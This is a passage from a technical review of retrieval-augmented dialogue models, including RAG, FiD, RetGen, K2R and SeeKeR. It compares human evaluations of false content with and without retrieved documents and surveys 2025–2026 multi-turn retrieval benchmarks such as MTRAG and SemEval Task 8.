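The two false replies have a combined probability of 51% with RAG-Token and 28% with RAG-Sequence. Once the reply begins with "Gouda", the Gouda document is probably its source (0.36 out of 0.54, or two-thirds). RAG-Sequence's formula in effect gives that document a weight of two-thirds from then on, while RAG-Token keeps its weight at 0.4. RAG-Sequence can still place Gouda in North Holland, mainly when the generator's stored knowledge supplies "Gouda" and the Edam document supplies the province. A good generator would reduce this risk in both versions by making "North Holland" less likely after "Gouda".

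Mixing documents can also be useful. When Lewis and colleagues asked RAG-Token for a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it named two of his novels, *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*, which appeared in different documents. The documents mattered most at the start of each title. After that, no single document stood out, and BART could complete both titles without any documents, so retrieval had prompted the model to use facts it already stored.

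RAG-Token can generate a reply with ordinary beam search because its formula gives one probability for each next token. RAG-Sequence needs a separate beam search for each document. It then has to score each candidate reply with the documents whose searches didn't produce it, or save time by treating the reply's probability given those documents as zero.

Neither version needs labels showing which document is right. The training loss is −log p(y | x). The retrieval weights are part of p(y | x), so minimizing the loss trains the query encoder along with BART. Lewis and colleagues left the passage encoder unchanged because changing it would make the stored vectors out of date.

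### Fusion-in-Decoder

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, let the model use all the documents at once. Their method, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), joins the question to each passage and encodes each pair separately. The decoder then attends to all the encodings together:

reply = Decoder( [ Encoder(x, z₁) ; Encoder(x, z₂) ; … ; Encoder(x, zₙ) ] )

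Encoding passages separately saves a lot of computation. Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens. If these were joined into a single sequence of 25,000 tokens, each encoder layer would compare 625 million pairs of positions. Separate encoding reduces this to 6.25 million. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that the order of the passages also has no effect on the reply, because the encoder doesn't record where each passage comes in the list.

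Because FiD's decoder can attend to all the retrieved documents at every token, it can combine evidence from several of them, but it can also mix up their facts, for example by joining "Gouda" to "North Holland". FiD doesn't use the retrieval weights, so its loss can't train the retriever. Shuster and colleagues therefore trained a retriever as part of a RAG model and then moved it into FiD, a combination they call FiD-RAG.

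GPT-2 can't use FiD without changes to its architecture, because it has no separate encoder.

### Searching for each turn

RAG-Turn, also from Shuster and colleagues, splits the conversation into parts and runs a separate search with each. In their main tests, the latest message is one query and all the earlier turns together are another. For the Presley conversation, this means one search about a favourite song and another about Presley, Graceland and Tennessee.

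They tried four ways to combine the results. Here x_t is one part of the conversation, and Z_t is the set of documents found for it.

- **Doc-Then-Turn** averages over the documents for each part and then combines the parts, at every token:

  p(y | x₁ … x_T) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_t Σ_(z in Z_t) p(z | x_t) p(yᵢ | x_t, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

- **Doc-Only** applies RAG-Token to each part alone, writes a candidate reply for each, and then rescores the candidates to choose one:

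  p(y | x_t) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_(z in Z_t) p(z | x_t) p(yᵢ | x_t, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

- **Turn-Token** pools all the documents and applies the RAG-Token formula to the full conversation.
- **Turn-Sequence** does the same with the RAG-Sequence formula.

The published formula for Doc-Then-Turn sums the T parts without weights, so each factor must be divided by T to be a probability.

Separate searches make it less likely that one topic dominates the results. But in Doc-Then-Turn and Doc-Only, each prediction uses only one part of the conversation. A prediction based on the earlier turns leaves out the user's latest question, and one based on the latest message lacks the context needed to identify whose songs the user means.

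### RetGen: training the search with a GPT-2 generator

*RetGen* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) builds a retrieval-grounded system around GPT-2. For dialogue, it starts from the 345-million-parameter DialoGPT, a fine-tuned GPT-2. The system searches the first two paragraphs of about 5.7 million Wikipedia articles.

As in the systems that receive a snippet, the document and the conversation form one sequence, with a separator between them and different token-type embeddings for each. Unusually, the conversation starts at position 0 and the document at position 400, beyond the end of any conversation in the data. GPT-2 learned in pre-training that consecutive positions belong to one continuous text, so the gap helps it treat the document as separate.

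RetGen trains the retriever and the generator together, without labels for the right document. The loss is

L = −log Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

where y is the human reply. A document is useful if it makes this reply more probable. For the retriever, the gradient of the reply's probability is

Σ_z [ p(y | x, z) − C ] p(z | x) ∇ log p(z | x)

C is the average of p(y | x, z) over the retrieved documents, weighted by p(z | x). Suppose the search returns two documents with equal weights, and the generator gives the human reply a probability of 0.010 with the first document and 0.002 with the second. The average is 0.006, so training raises the first document's score and lowers the second's.

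RAG's query encoder learns from the same kind of signal. RetGen also trains the passage encoder, which gradually makes the stored vectors outdated, so it rebuilds the index every 200 training steps.

During generation, RetGen runs the model once for each document and averages the predictions at every token, as RAG-Token does. It also updates the documents' weights as the reply grows, so in the cheese example the Gouda document's weight would increase after the word "Gouda". Zhang, Sun and colleagues observed that the weights usually concentrated on fewer documents as a reply continued. An optional last step samples 16 replies and picks the one from which a second model can best predict the conversation and the documents. This penalises replies that would suit any conversation.

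The training signal rewards documents that help predict the human reply, whether or not they support it. One of the paper's examples of a good reply shows the problem. A user mentions an anti-drug slogan that appeared in arcade games imported into North America from 1989 to 2000. The retrieved document describes the slogan as part of a campaign that Richard Nixon started in 1971. RetGen replies that Nixon "was in charge during that period of history", but Nixon left office in 1974.

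RetGen can also pick the wrong fact from the right document. When asked about Barack Obama's grandfather, it gave the name of Obama's father, which was in the same document.

### Writing the knowledge before the reply

A RAG or FiD model has to find the relevant facts in its documents and write a suitable reply in one step. Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021), in *Reason first, then respond*, attribute some familiar errors to this, such as joining parts of several documents into a false claim or ignoring the documents and giving a generic reply. Their system, K2R (short for Knowledge to Response), divides the work:

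1. A knowledge model receives the conversation, searches Wikipedia and writes a short piece of knowledge.
2. A response model receives the conversation and that knowledge, between special tokens, and writes the reply.

The knowledge model and the response model can be separate models or one model trained for both tasks. In the main version for Wizard of Wikipedia, the knowledge model is RAG-Token and the response model is BART. During training, the response model receives the gold knowledge, so it has the same task as the GPT-2 systems that start with a snippet.

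Training only on correct knowledge makes the response model rely too heavily on whatever the knowledge model writes. Adolphs and colleagues therefore tried adding a confidence score to the response model's input. For each training example, they drew a number p between 0 and 1 and, with probability 1 − p, replaced the correct knowledge with random knowledge. The score was 10p, rounded to a whole number. After training, a developer can set the score to 10 to make the reply follow the knowledge closely, or to 0 to let the model ignore it.

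Because the knowledge is ordinary text, a developer can read it to see whether an error came from the first step or the second, and can also replace it. In a conversation about huskies, Adolphs and colleagues inserted a made-up sentence about the dogs delivering hot drinks for companies such as Starbucks. The response model then generated a reply stating that huskies work as delivery dogs for Starbucks. The first step can also invent facts, because it generates its sentence, and its mistakes can pass into the reply in the same way.

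Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, added an internet search. Their system, SeeKeR, uses one model three times for each reply:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Conversation | A search query |
| Knowledge | Conversation and up to five web documents | One or more relevant sentences or phrases from the documents |
| Reply | Conversation and the knowledge | The reply |

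Special tokens indicate which task the model should perform. The researchers trained the search step on 42,306 queries that people had written during conversations. Unlike a vector, a written query is something people can read and correct, and it works with ordinary search engines, which cover recent news. However, it usually has only a few words, while a vector can carry information from a much longer conversation.

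The dialogue version of SeeKeR is an encoder-decoder model with 2.7 billion parameters that processes documents with FiD. Shuster, Komeili and colleagues also built a decoder-only version from GPT-2, which continues a text instead of holding a conversation. In its knowledge step, GPT-2 receives the documents followed by the text so far, as one sequence. This is the concatenated format with a search added beforehand, and the documents have to share GPT-2's small window with the text. In the last step, the chosen knowledge comes after the text, just before the continuation.

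Copying a single passage should make it harder to mix facts from different documents, but a model can still confuse facts within a single page. When SeeKeR continued a prompt about the critic Terry Teachout, its search found a page that mentioned both his books and Michelle Alexander's, and it credited him with her book *The New Jim Crow*. The documents can also be wrong. SeeKeR repeated IMDb's birth year for the film director Wong Kar-wai, 1956, while Wikipedia gave 1958.

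SeeKeR runs a search before every reply, even if the user has only said thank you. Its knowledge step must then produce at least ten tokens, so the reply step always receives text to work into the conversation. Shuster, Komeili and colleagues give examples in which SeeKeR recited facts or stayed on a topic that didn't interest the user. They suggest letting the model decide when to use knowledge, as the earlier chatbot BlenderBot 2 did.

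### Search in current assistants

Assistants in 2025 and 2026 make this choice for each message. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may search when current information from the web would improve its reply, and users can also select search. OpenAI also says that when ChatGPT sends a request to an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the user's words as one or more targeted queries. This avoids much of the difficulty of using a conversation as a query. For example, the question about "his songs" could become "most popular Elvis Presley songs".

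The model can also search again after seeing the first results. In programs that use Anthropic's web search tool, the company says, its model Claude decides from the prompt when to search and may search several times before writing a reply with citations. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, adds that Claude can use earlier results to refine its queries. If a user asks what else the director of *Mean Girls* has made, one search can find the director's name and the next can find that person's films. Developers can limit the number of searches. ReGReT's second search served a similar purpose, but it always used the draft reply as the query.

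*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists research systems that use similar methods. Some have a language model rewrite the query, and others start a search when the model needs more information.

A basic web search adds its results to Claude's context window as text, so the last step still resembles SeeKeR's concatenated format, but with a much larger window. Anthropic notes that much of this text can be irrelevant to the request and offers a way to filter it.

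Claude normally answers without searching when a request needs only established facts, creative writing or analysis of text the user has supplied, or when the user is just saying hello. Developers can change this in the system prompt. Skipping the search saves time and keeps facts out of small talk. But for established facts, the model has to judge correctly whether its stored knowledge is reliable. If it answers the question about Gouda's name from memory and adds an invented founding date, the user has no retrieved document to check the reply against.

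## What comparisons between stored and retrieved knowledge found

A system that retrieves a source for its claims can still misstate the source, mix it up with another or fail to use it. Shuster and colleagues, who adapted RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) for dialogue, therefore had researchers from their own lab check 100 replies from each system for false content. The replies were to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations on unseen topics. The judges were well qualified but not independent. They marked whether each reply contained any factual errors, whether it contained some correct knowledge and whether it engaged them.

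All the systems below generate replies with BART. The first has only its stored knowledge, and the others search Wikipedia.

| System | Documents | Some false content | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
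| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The fall from 68.2% to 7.9% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance can't explain it. In one conversation, the user said the footballer Thierry Henry was a favourite player. BART without retrieval replied that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token gave the correct year, 1977, and described him as a French coach and former player. FiD-RAG called him the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but not when they wrote the paper.

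Shuster and colleagues conclude that greater factuality does not seem to reduce conversational ability. But BART without retrieval was the most engaging of the nine systems they tested. FiD-RAG scored 7.5 points lower than BART, which is within sampling error, while RAG-Sequence scored 14.3 points lower, which is not.

Knowledge F1, the word overlap between a response and the gold knowledge, also improved with retrieval. On seen topics in the validation set, BART scored 17.7 with no knowledge, 26.0 with five documents retrieved by RAG-Token and 61.2 with the gold sentence in its input. The gap between the last two scores overstates the value of a perfect search, since several sentences usually suit a turn. Nobody judged the version with gold knowledge for false content, so its error rate is unknown.

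Retrieval also helped on unfamiliar topics. Knowledge F1 fell from 17.4 on seen test topics to 15.0 on unseen ones for BART alone, but only from 29.6 to 27.8 for FiD-RAG.

A larger generator did not make better use of the documents. Shuster and colleagues combined RAG-Token with three sizes of BlenderBot, a chatbot pre-trained on social media conversations. Perplexity improved with size, but Knowledge F1 on seen topics fell from 23.9 with 90 million parameters to 23.2 with 400 million and 20.2 with 3 billion. The researchers suggest that the largest model relied more on its conversational fluency and less on the documents.

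### When more documents make replies worse

Giving FiD-RAG 25 documents instead of five raised its rate of false content by 11.9 points (±9.4). RAG-Token's rate rose by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. With more documents, both systems became slightly more engaging and less knowledgeable, and so more like BART alone.

Knowledge F1 on the validation set's seen topics shows the same problem over a wider range:

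| Documents | FiD-RAG | RAG-Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| 25 | 21.2 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 18.0 | 27.8 |
| 100 | 15.9 | – |

With 100 documents, FiD-RAG scored lower than BART did with none. RAG-Sequence was stable, probably because it bases each candidate reply on a single document, while FiD's decoder attends to all the documents together. Ordinary F1 and perplexity would not have revealed the problem. When RAG-Token used 25 documents instead of five, its Knowledge F1 fell from 26.0 to 24.5, but its F1 rose slightly and its perplexity stayed the same.

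### K2R and the cost of committing to one fact

Adolphs and colleagues repeated the human evaluation for K2R, which writes a piece of knowledge before it writes the reply. They asked the judges the same questions and used the first 100 turns of the unseen test set.

| System | Some false content | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 64% | 32% | 52% |
| BART with RAG-Token | 16% | 94% | 66% |
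| K2R | 7% | 92% | 53% |

BART and RAG-Token produced false content at rates close to those in the first evaluation, which makes the main result more credible. However, the two research teams overlapped, so this is not an independent replication. K2R's 9-point advantage over RAG-Token is only just larger than the margin of sampling error, which is almost 9 points.

Retrieval lowered the engagingness score in the first evaluation, where BART alone scored 85.5%, but raised it in the second, where BART alone scored 52%. Together, these results don't establish whether retrieval makes a system more or less engaging.

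K2R had a perplexity of 17.9 on seen topics, worse than the 14.7 of BART alone, even though it produced far less false content in the human evaluation. Adolphs and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to the response model's training, which always supplied the correct knowledge. The model therefore gives a high probability to words from the predicted knowledge, and perplexity rises if the human writer used a different fact. Adding a confidence score to the input reduced perplexity to between 13.6 and 14.3, depending on the score.

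Adolphs and colleagues also tested the models on real questions from Google searches, with answers in Wikipedia. Only 13.8% of the RAG dialogue model's replies contained the right answer, compared with 4.2% for BART alone. A retrieval system trained to answer questions reached 46.7%. When they used that system for K2R's first step, without further training, 39.0% of the conversational replies contained the right answer. This rose to 46.3% when K2R generated more candidate replies and favored those containing the predicted answer. The dialogue model had access to the same encyclopedia, so its low score came from how it searched and used the documents.

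### GPT-2 with a search engine

The human evaluations above used BART, but Shuster, Komeili and colleagues tested retrieval on GPT-2 itself as part of their work on SeeKeR. They tested prompt completion rather than dialogue. They took 100 topics from Wikipedia's list of events in January 2022, such as the prime minister of Haiti and the Rio Carnival, and asked the model to continue a prompt that named the topic and mentioned that there had been recent developments.

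Judges with internet access marked whether each continuation contained any true information, any false information, and any mention of events from January or February 2022. A continuation could contain both true and false information.

| Model | Some true content | Some false content | Recent event | Sensible continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 15% | 68% | 1% | 81% |
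| with SeeKeR | 34% | 54% | 13% | 75% |
| GPT-2, 762 million | 18% | 71% | 0% | 81% |
| with SeeKeR | 36% | 51% | 8% | 68% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 14% | 73% | 0% | 81% |
| with SeeKeR | 43% | 58% | 15% | 77% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 58% | 62% | 4% | 82% |

For the largest GPT-2, true content rose by 29 points and false content fell by 15, with margins of error of 12 and 13 points. The gain in true content is much clearer than the reduction in false content. SeeKeR's GPT-2 had also been trained to write search queries, copy knowledge and use it, so the search results may not explain the whole improvement. The topics also favoured retrieval, because the events happened years after GPT-2's training. A test on facts from before 2019 would be a fairer comparison.

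Shuster, Komeili and colleagues report that even the smallest SeeKeR model produced fewer hallucinations than GPT-3, which is 500 times larger. The difference is 8 points, which could be due to chance because the test used 100 prompts. SeeKeR's advantage on recent events is clearer, but GPT-3 produced more continuations with true content.

More than half of the largest SeeKeR's continuations still contained false information. One error came from mixing up two authors on the same web page. Other continuations were not relevant to the prompt. When prompted for recent developments concerning William Ellinghaus, SeeKeR correctly described his roles on two public bodies during New York's fiscal crisis, which had happened decades earlier. Adding "January 2022" to the search query lowered the rate of false content from 58% to 51% and raised the share of continuations about recent events from 15%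 to 19%, but it also lowered the share of sensible continuations from 77% to 71%.

An automatic test on ordinary web pages gave a less favourable result. GPT-2 XL's continuations had a word-overlap F1 of 15.8 without documents. SeeKeR scored 14.0 with documents from a search and 28.1 with documents selected for their similarity to the correct continuation. The lower score with search doesn't show that searching made GPT-2 less truthful, because the documents it found may have contained good information that was absent from the single reference continuation.

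### What RetGen's random documents reveal

Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared RetGen, which trains its search and its generator together, with several versions of the 345-million-parameter DialoGPT. They tested the models on Reddit conversations whose threads linked to Wikipedia. NIST is a metric similar to BLEU that gives more credit for uncommon word sequences.

| Knowledge in the input | NIST | BLEU-4 | Words per reply |
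|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 2.34 | 12.0 |
| A random document | 2.03 | 1.91 | 18.0 |
| The linked document | 2.37 | 2.57 | 15.1 |
| Four documents found by RetGen | 2.40 | 2.52 | 15.3 |

RetGen did about as well as the version that received the linked document, so its search worked well by these measures. But giving the model a random document produced more than half of the improvement in NIST. The random document can't have supplied relevant facts, so much of that gain must have another cause, perhaps the longer replies. BLEU-4 fell with the random document, which suggests relevance still mattered. Few of the other studies included this control, which would be useful in all of them.

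Judges preferred RetGen's replies to DialoGPT's for informativeness by 44.5% to 27.7%, and for coherence with the conversation by 43.7% to 28.0%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not ask them whether the replies were true, and left factuality to future work. The results are therefore evidence that retrieval makes replies more informative, but not that it reduces false statements.

### The case for stored knowledge

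If a model has already learned enough facts, a developer might avoid the time a search takes and the longer input that documents create. Zhao, Wu and Xu (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Knowledgeable to Ground Open Domain Dialogues?*, argued that this was possible. They fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations without the knowledge snippets and compared it with DRD, then the strongest published system on the dataset, which received them.

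Four native speakers judged replies to 500 conversations from each test set and could use search engines to check facts. A reply that contained no knowledge also counted as having no correct knowledge, so the share of replies with incorrect knowledge is the share with any knowledge minus the share with correct knowledge.

| Topics | System | Coherent | Contains knowledge | Correct knowledge | Incorrect knowledge |
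|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | GPT-2 without knowledge | 80.4% | 77.4% | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| | DRD with knowledge | 74.6% | 67.8% | 50.4% | 17.4% |
| Unseen | GPT-2 without knowledge | 82.2% | 74.6% | 41.4% | 33.2% |
| | DRD with knowledge | 74.8% | 64.2% | 42.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-2 was more coherent than DRD and made factual claims more often. It gave correct knowledge nearly as often as DRD, and Zhao, Wu and Xu conclude that pre-trained models are knowledgeable enough to ground conversations. But GPT-2 also gave incorrect knowledge in 11 to 12 more replies per hundred. Its errors were often in dates, numbers and places. In one reply, Elvis Presley moved to Nashville at 14 in 1926, nine years before he was born. In another, Luca Pacioli developed accounting in 1795, although the conversation had already given the date as 1494. The two systems differ in both model and knowledge source, so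 the comparison can't show how much GPT-2 would have gained from a snippet. Zhao, Wu and Xu suggest combining pre-trained models with external knowledge.

In *Retrieval-Free Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Response Generation with Adapters*, Xu, Ishii and colleagues (2021) tried to store more facts in the smallest GPT-2. Their system, KnowExpert, adds four sets of small trainable layers, called adapters, and trains each set on Wikipedia sentences about a different group of topics. A topic model determines how much each set contributes to a reply. The system never searches for a document, so its response time doesn't grow with the size of the document collection.

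Xu and colleagues compared KnowExpert with other systems based on GPT-2, including the two from Zhao and colleagues' earlier work on knowledge selection. The figures are F1 scores against the human reply.

| Where the knowledge is | Wizard of Wikipedia, seen | Unseen | CMU-DoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's own weights | 17.0 | 16.3 | 11.8 |
| GPT-2's weights and the adapters | 18.7 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
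| The input, cut off at the limit | 18.7 | 18.3 | 10.8 |
| The input, after selection (KnowledGPT) | 22.0 | 20.5 | 13.5 |

Storing extra knowledge helped mainly on seen topics, where the gain over ordinary GPT-2 was 1.7 points, compared with 0.4 on unseen topics. KnowledGPT scored highest on all three test sets, but it chose from candidate sentences supplied with the dataset and didn't have to search Wikipedia.

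Judges found KnowExpert's replies more informative than ordinary GPT-2's in 57.7% of comparisons on seen topics and 59.3% on unseen ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its replies frequently contain factual errors. When they used only the set of adapters trained mainly on geography, GPT-2 generated a reply that said orcs are native to the Italian peninsula. With all four sets, its reply correctly described them as fictional creatures from *Dungeons & Dragons*. The researchers did not report a separate rate of false content, so their results do not show that adapters make GPT-2 reliable.

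### Why 81.2% and 68.2% cannot be ranked

In the 2022 data audit, 81.2% of Wizard of Wikipedia replies from GPT-2, which was given a knowledge snippet, contained unsupported content. The study that reported 68.2% for BART, which was given no knowledge, counted something different, so the lower figure is not evidence that a model without knowledge hallucinates less.

The audit counted everything the snippet didn't support, including opinions and true facts. Shuster and colleagues' judges counted only false statements, so they would have accepted a true fact from outside the snippet but rejected an error copied from it. The models, judges and topics also differed.

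Even among systems that received no knowledge, the reported rates vary widely:

| System | What people counted | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, Shuster and colleagues | Replies with any false content | Researchers in the lab | 68.2% |
| BART, Adolphs and colleagues | The same | Expert annotators | 64% |
| GPT-2, Zhao, Wu and Xu | Replies with incorrect knowledge | Four native speakers | 33.2% |
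| BlenderBot, Shuster, Komeili and colleagues | Factually incorrect turns in a live chat | Crowdworkers | 9.1% |

The first three rows all concern unseen topics in Wizard of Wikipedia, but they don't show that GPT-2 was twice as truthful as BART, because one study measured whether any part of the reply was false and the other measured whether its knowledge was correct. The BlenderBot figure comes from people who chatted with the system and marked each of its turns, and they may have checked fewer facts than researchers examining single replies. In that study, SeeKeR's rate was 3.9% and FiD-RAG's was 7.9%, which doesn't make SeeKeR twice as accurate. Comparisons are safest within a study, where the same people judged every system by the same rules.

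What is missing is a controlled comparison that uses the same fine-tuned GPT-2, conversations and decoding method throughout and changes only the knowledge. One condition would have no knowledge, and the others would have retrieved documents, the gold snippet or a random document. The same judges would then check every reply for both support and truth. The existing studies each did part of this:

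- Shuster and colleagues compared BART with no, retrieved and gold knowledge, but people judged only the first two conditions.
- Zhang, Sun and colleagues had all four conditions with DialoGPT, but nobody checked the replies for truth.
- Shuster, Komeili and colleagues checked GPT-2 for truth with and without a search, but on prompts instead of conversations and without gold documents.

Given the results from BART and SeeKeR, retrieval would probably reduce false content in GPT-2's dialogue. Those results don't show how large the reduction would be, or how a good search would compare with a gold snippet.

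### Conversations with retrieval in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks focus on whether a system can keep finding and using the right documents as a conversation develops. For *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) collected 110 conversations averaging 7.7 turns. Annotators questioned a live retrieval system, corrected its choice of passages and edited its answers. The documents came from Wikipedia, a financial forum, government websites and technical manuals. In each of the 842 test items, a system must reply to one turn.

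The search was much worse after the first turn. With the best of three retrievers and a language model rewriting each question, the top five results contained 89% of the relevant passages on first turns but only 47% on later ones. Without rewriting, searching with the user's last message worked better than searching with the whole conversation, which often returned the same passages again. Shuster and colleagues had found the opposite, possibly because they trained their query encoder on conversations, whereas Katsis and colleagues used existing retrievers.

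Katsis and colleagues then gave nine language models the correct passages, the correct passages mixed with other search results, or only the search results. Judge models compared each answer with the human one on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Correct passages | Correct passages with others | Search results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
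| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Irrelevant passages therefore lowered the scores even when the right ones were present. A separate score for faithfulness to the passages fell less for GPT-4o, from 0.69 to 0.65. For the human answers, it fell from 0.86 to 0.67, although the answers had not changed. The search results often lacked the evidence for a good answer, so a low faithfulness score in this condition can be due to the search as well as the writer.

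People rated answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, compared with 3.8 for the human answers. The models matched or nearly matched the human writers on naturalness. All nine models did much worse on questions that the documents couldn't answer, which was their most serious weakness.

Some newer models are better at admitting when they don't know. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 666 harder items. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models often said they didn't know when the documents had no answer. Ambiguous questions remained difficult because the models tended to pick one meaning and answer without asking the user. GPT-OSS-120B had the best overall scores, but it was also one of the judges and may have favored its own answers. Its judgments agreed with human ones about as well as GPT-4o-mini's did, which reduces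 this concern but doesn't remove it.

A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 8, used the same kind of data. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won the part with supplied passages. Seven language models each wrote an answer, and GPT-4o-mini picked the one it rated most faithful. The system scored 0.783, against 0.639 for the best baseline. Among the single models, GLM-4.6 scored 0.75, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.74 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. All of these are now older models.

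The competition had a flaw that helped the winning system. All 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages, so a program could identify them without reading any text. Bondarenko and colleagues answered these with a fixed "I don't have an answer" and got a perfect score on them. On answerable questions, their system scored only slightly higher than the best single model, 0.785 to 0.782. In real use, a search for an unanswerable question usually returns irrelevant passages, so the model has to recognise that they don't contain the answer.

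Other teams had more difficulty. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports placing 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29 in the two parts that required written answers, which it attributes mainly to having no special handling for unanswerable questions. In *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026) scored 0.65 when a language model judged their answers against the human ones, but only 0.27 for faithfulness. Their combined score was only 0.324 because the competition used a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one part is low.

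None of these benchmarks compares a model's answers with and without documents, so they can't measure how much retrieval improves on stored knowledge.
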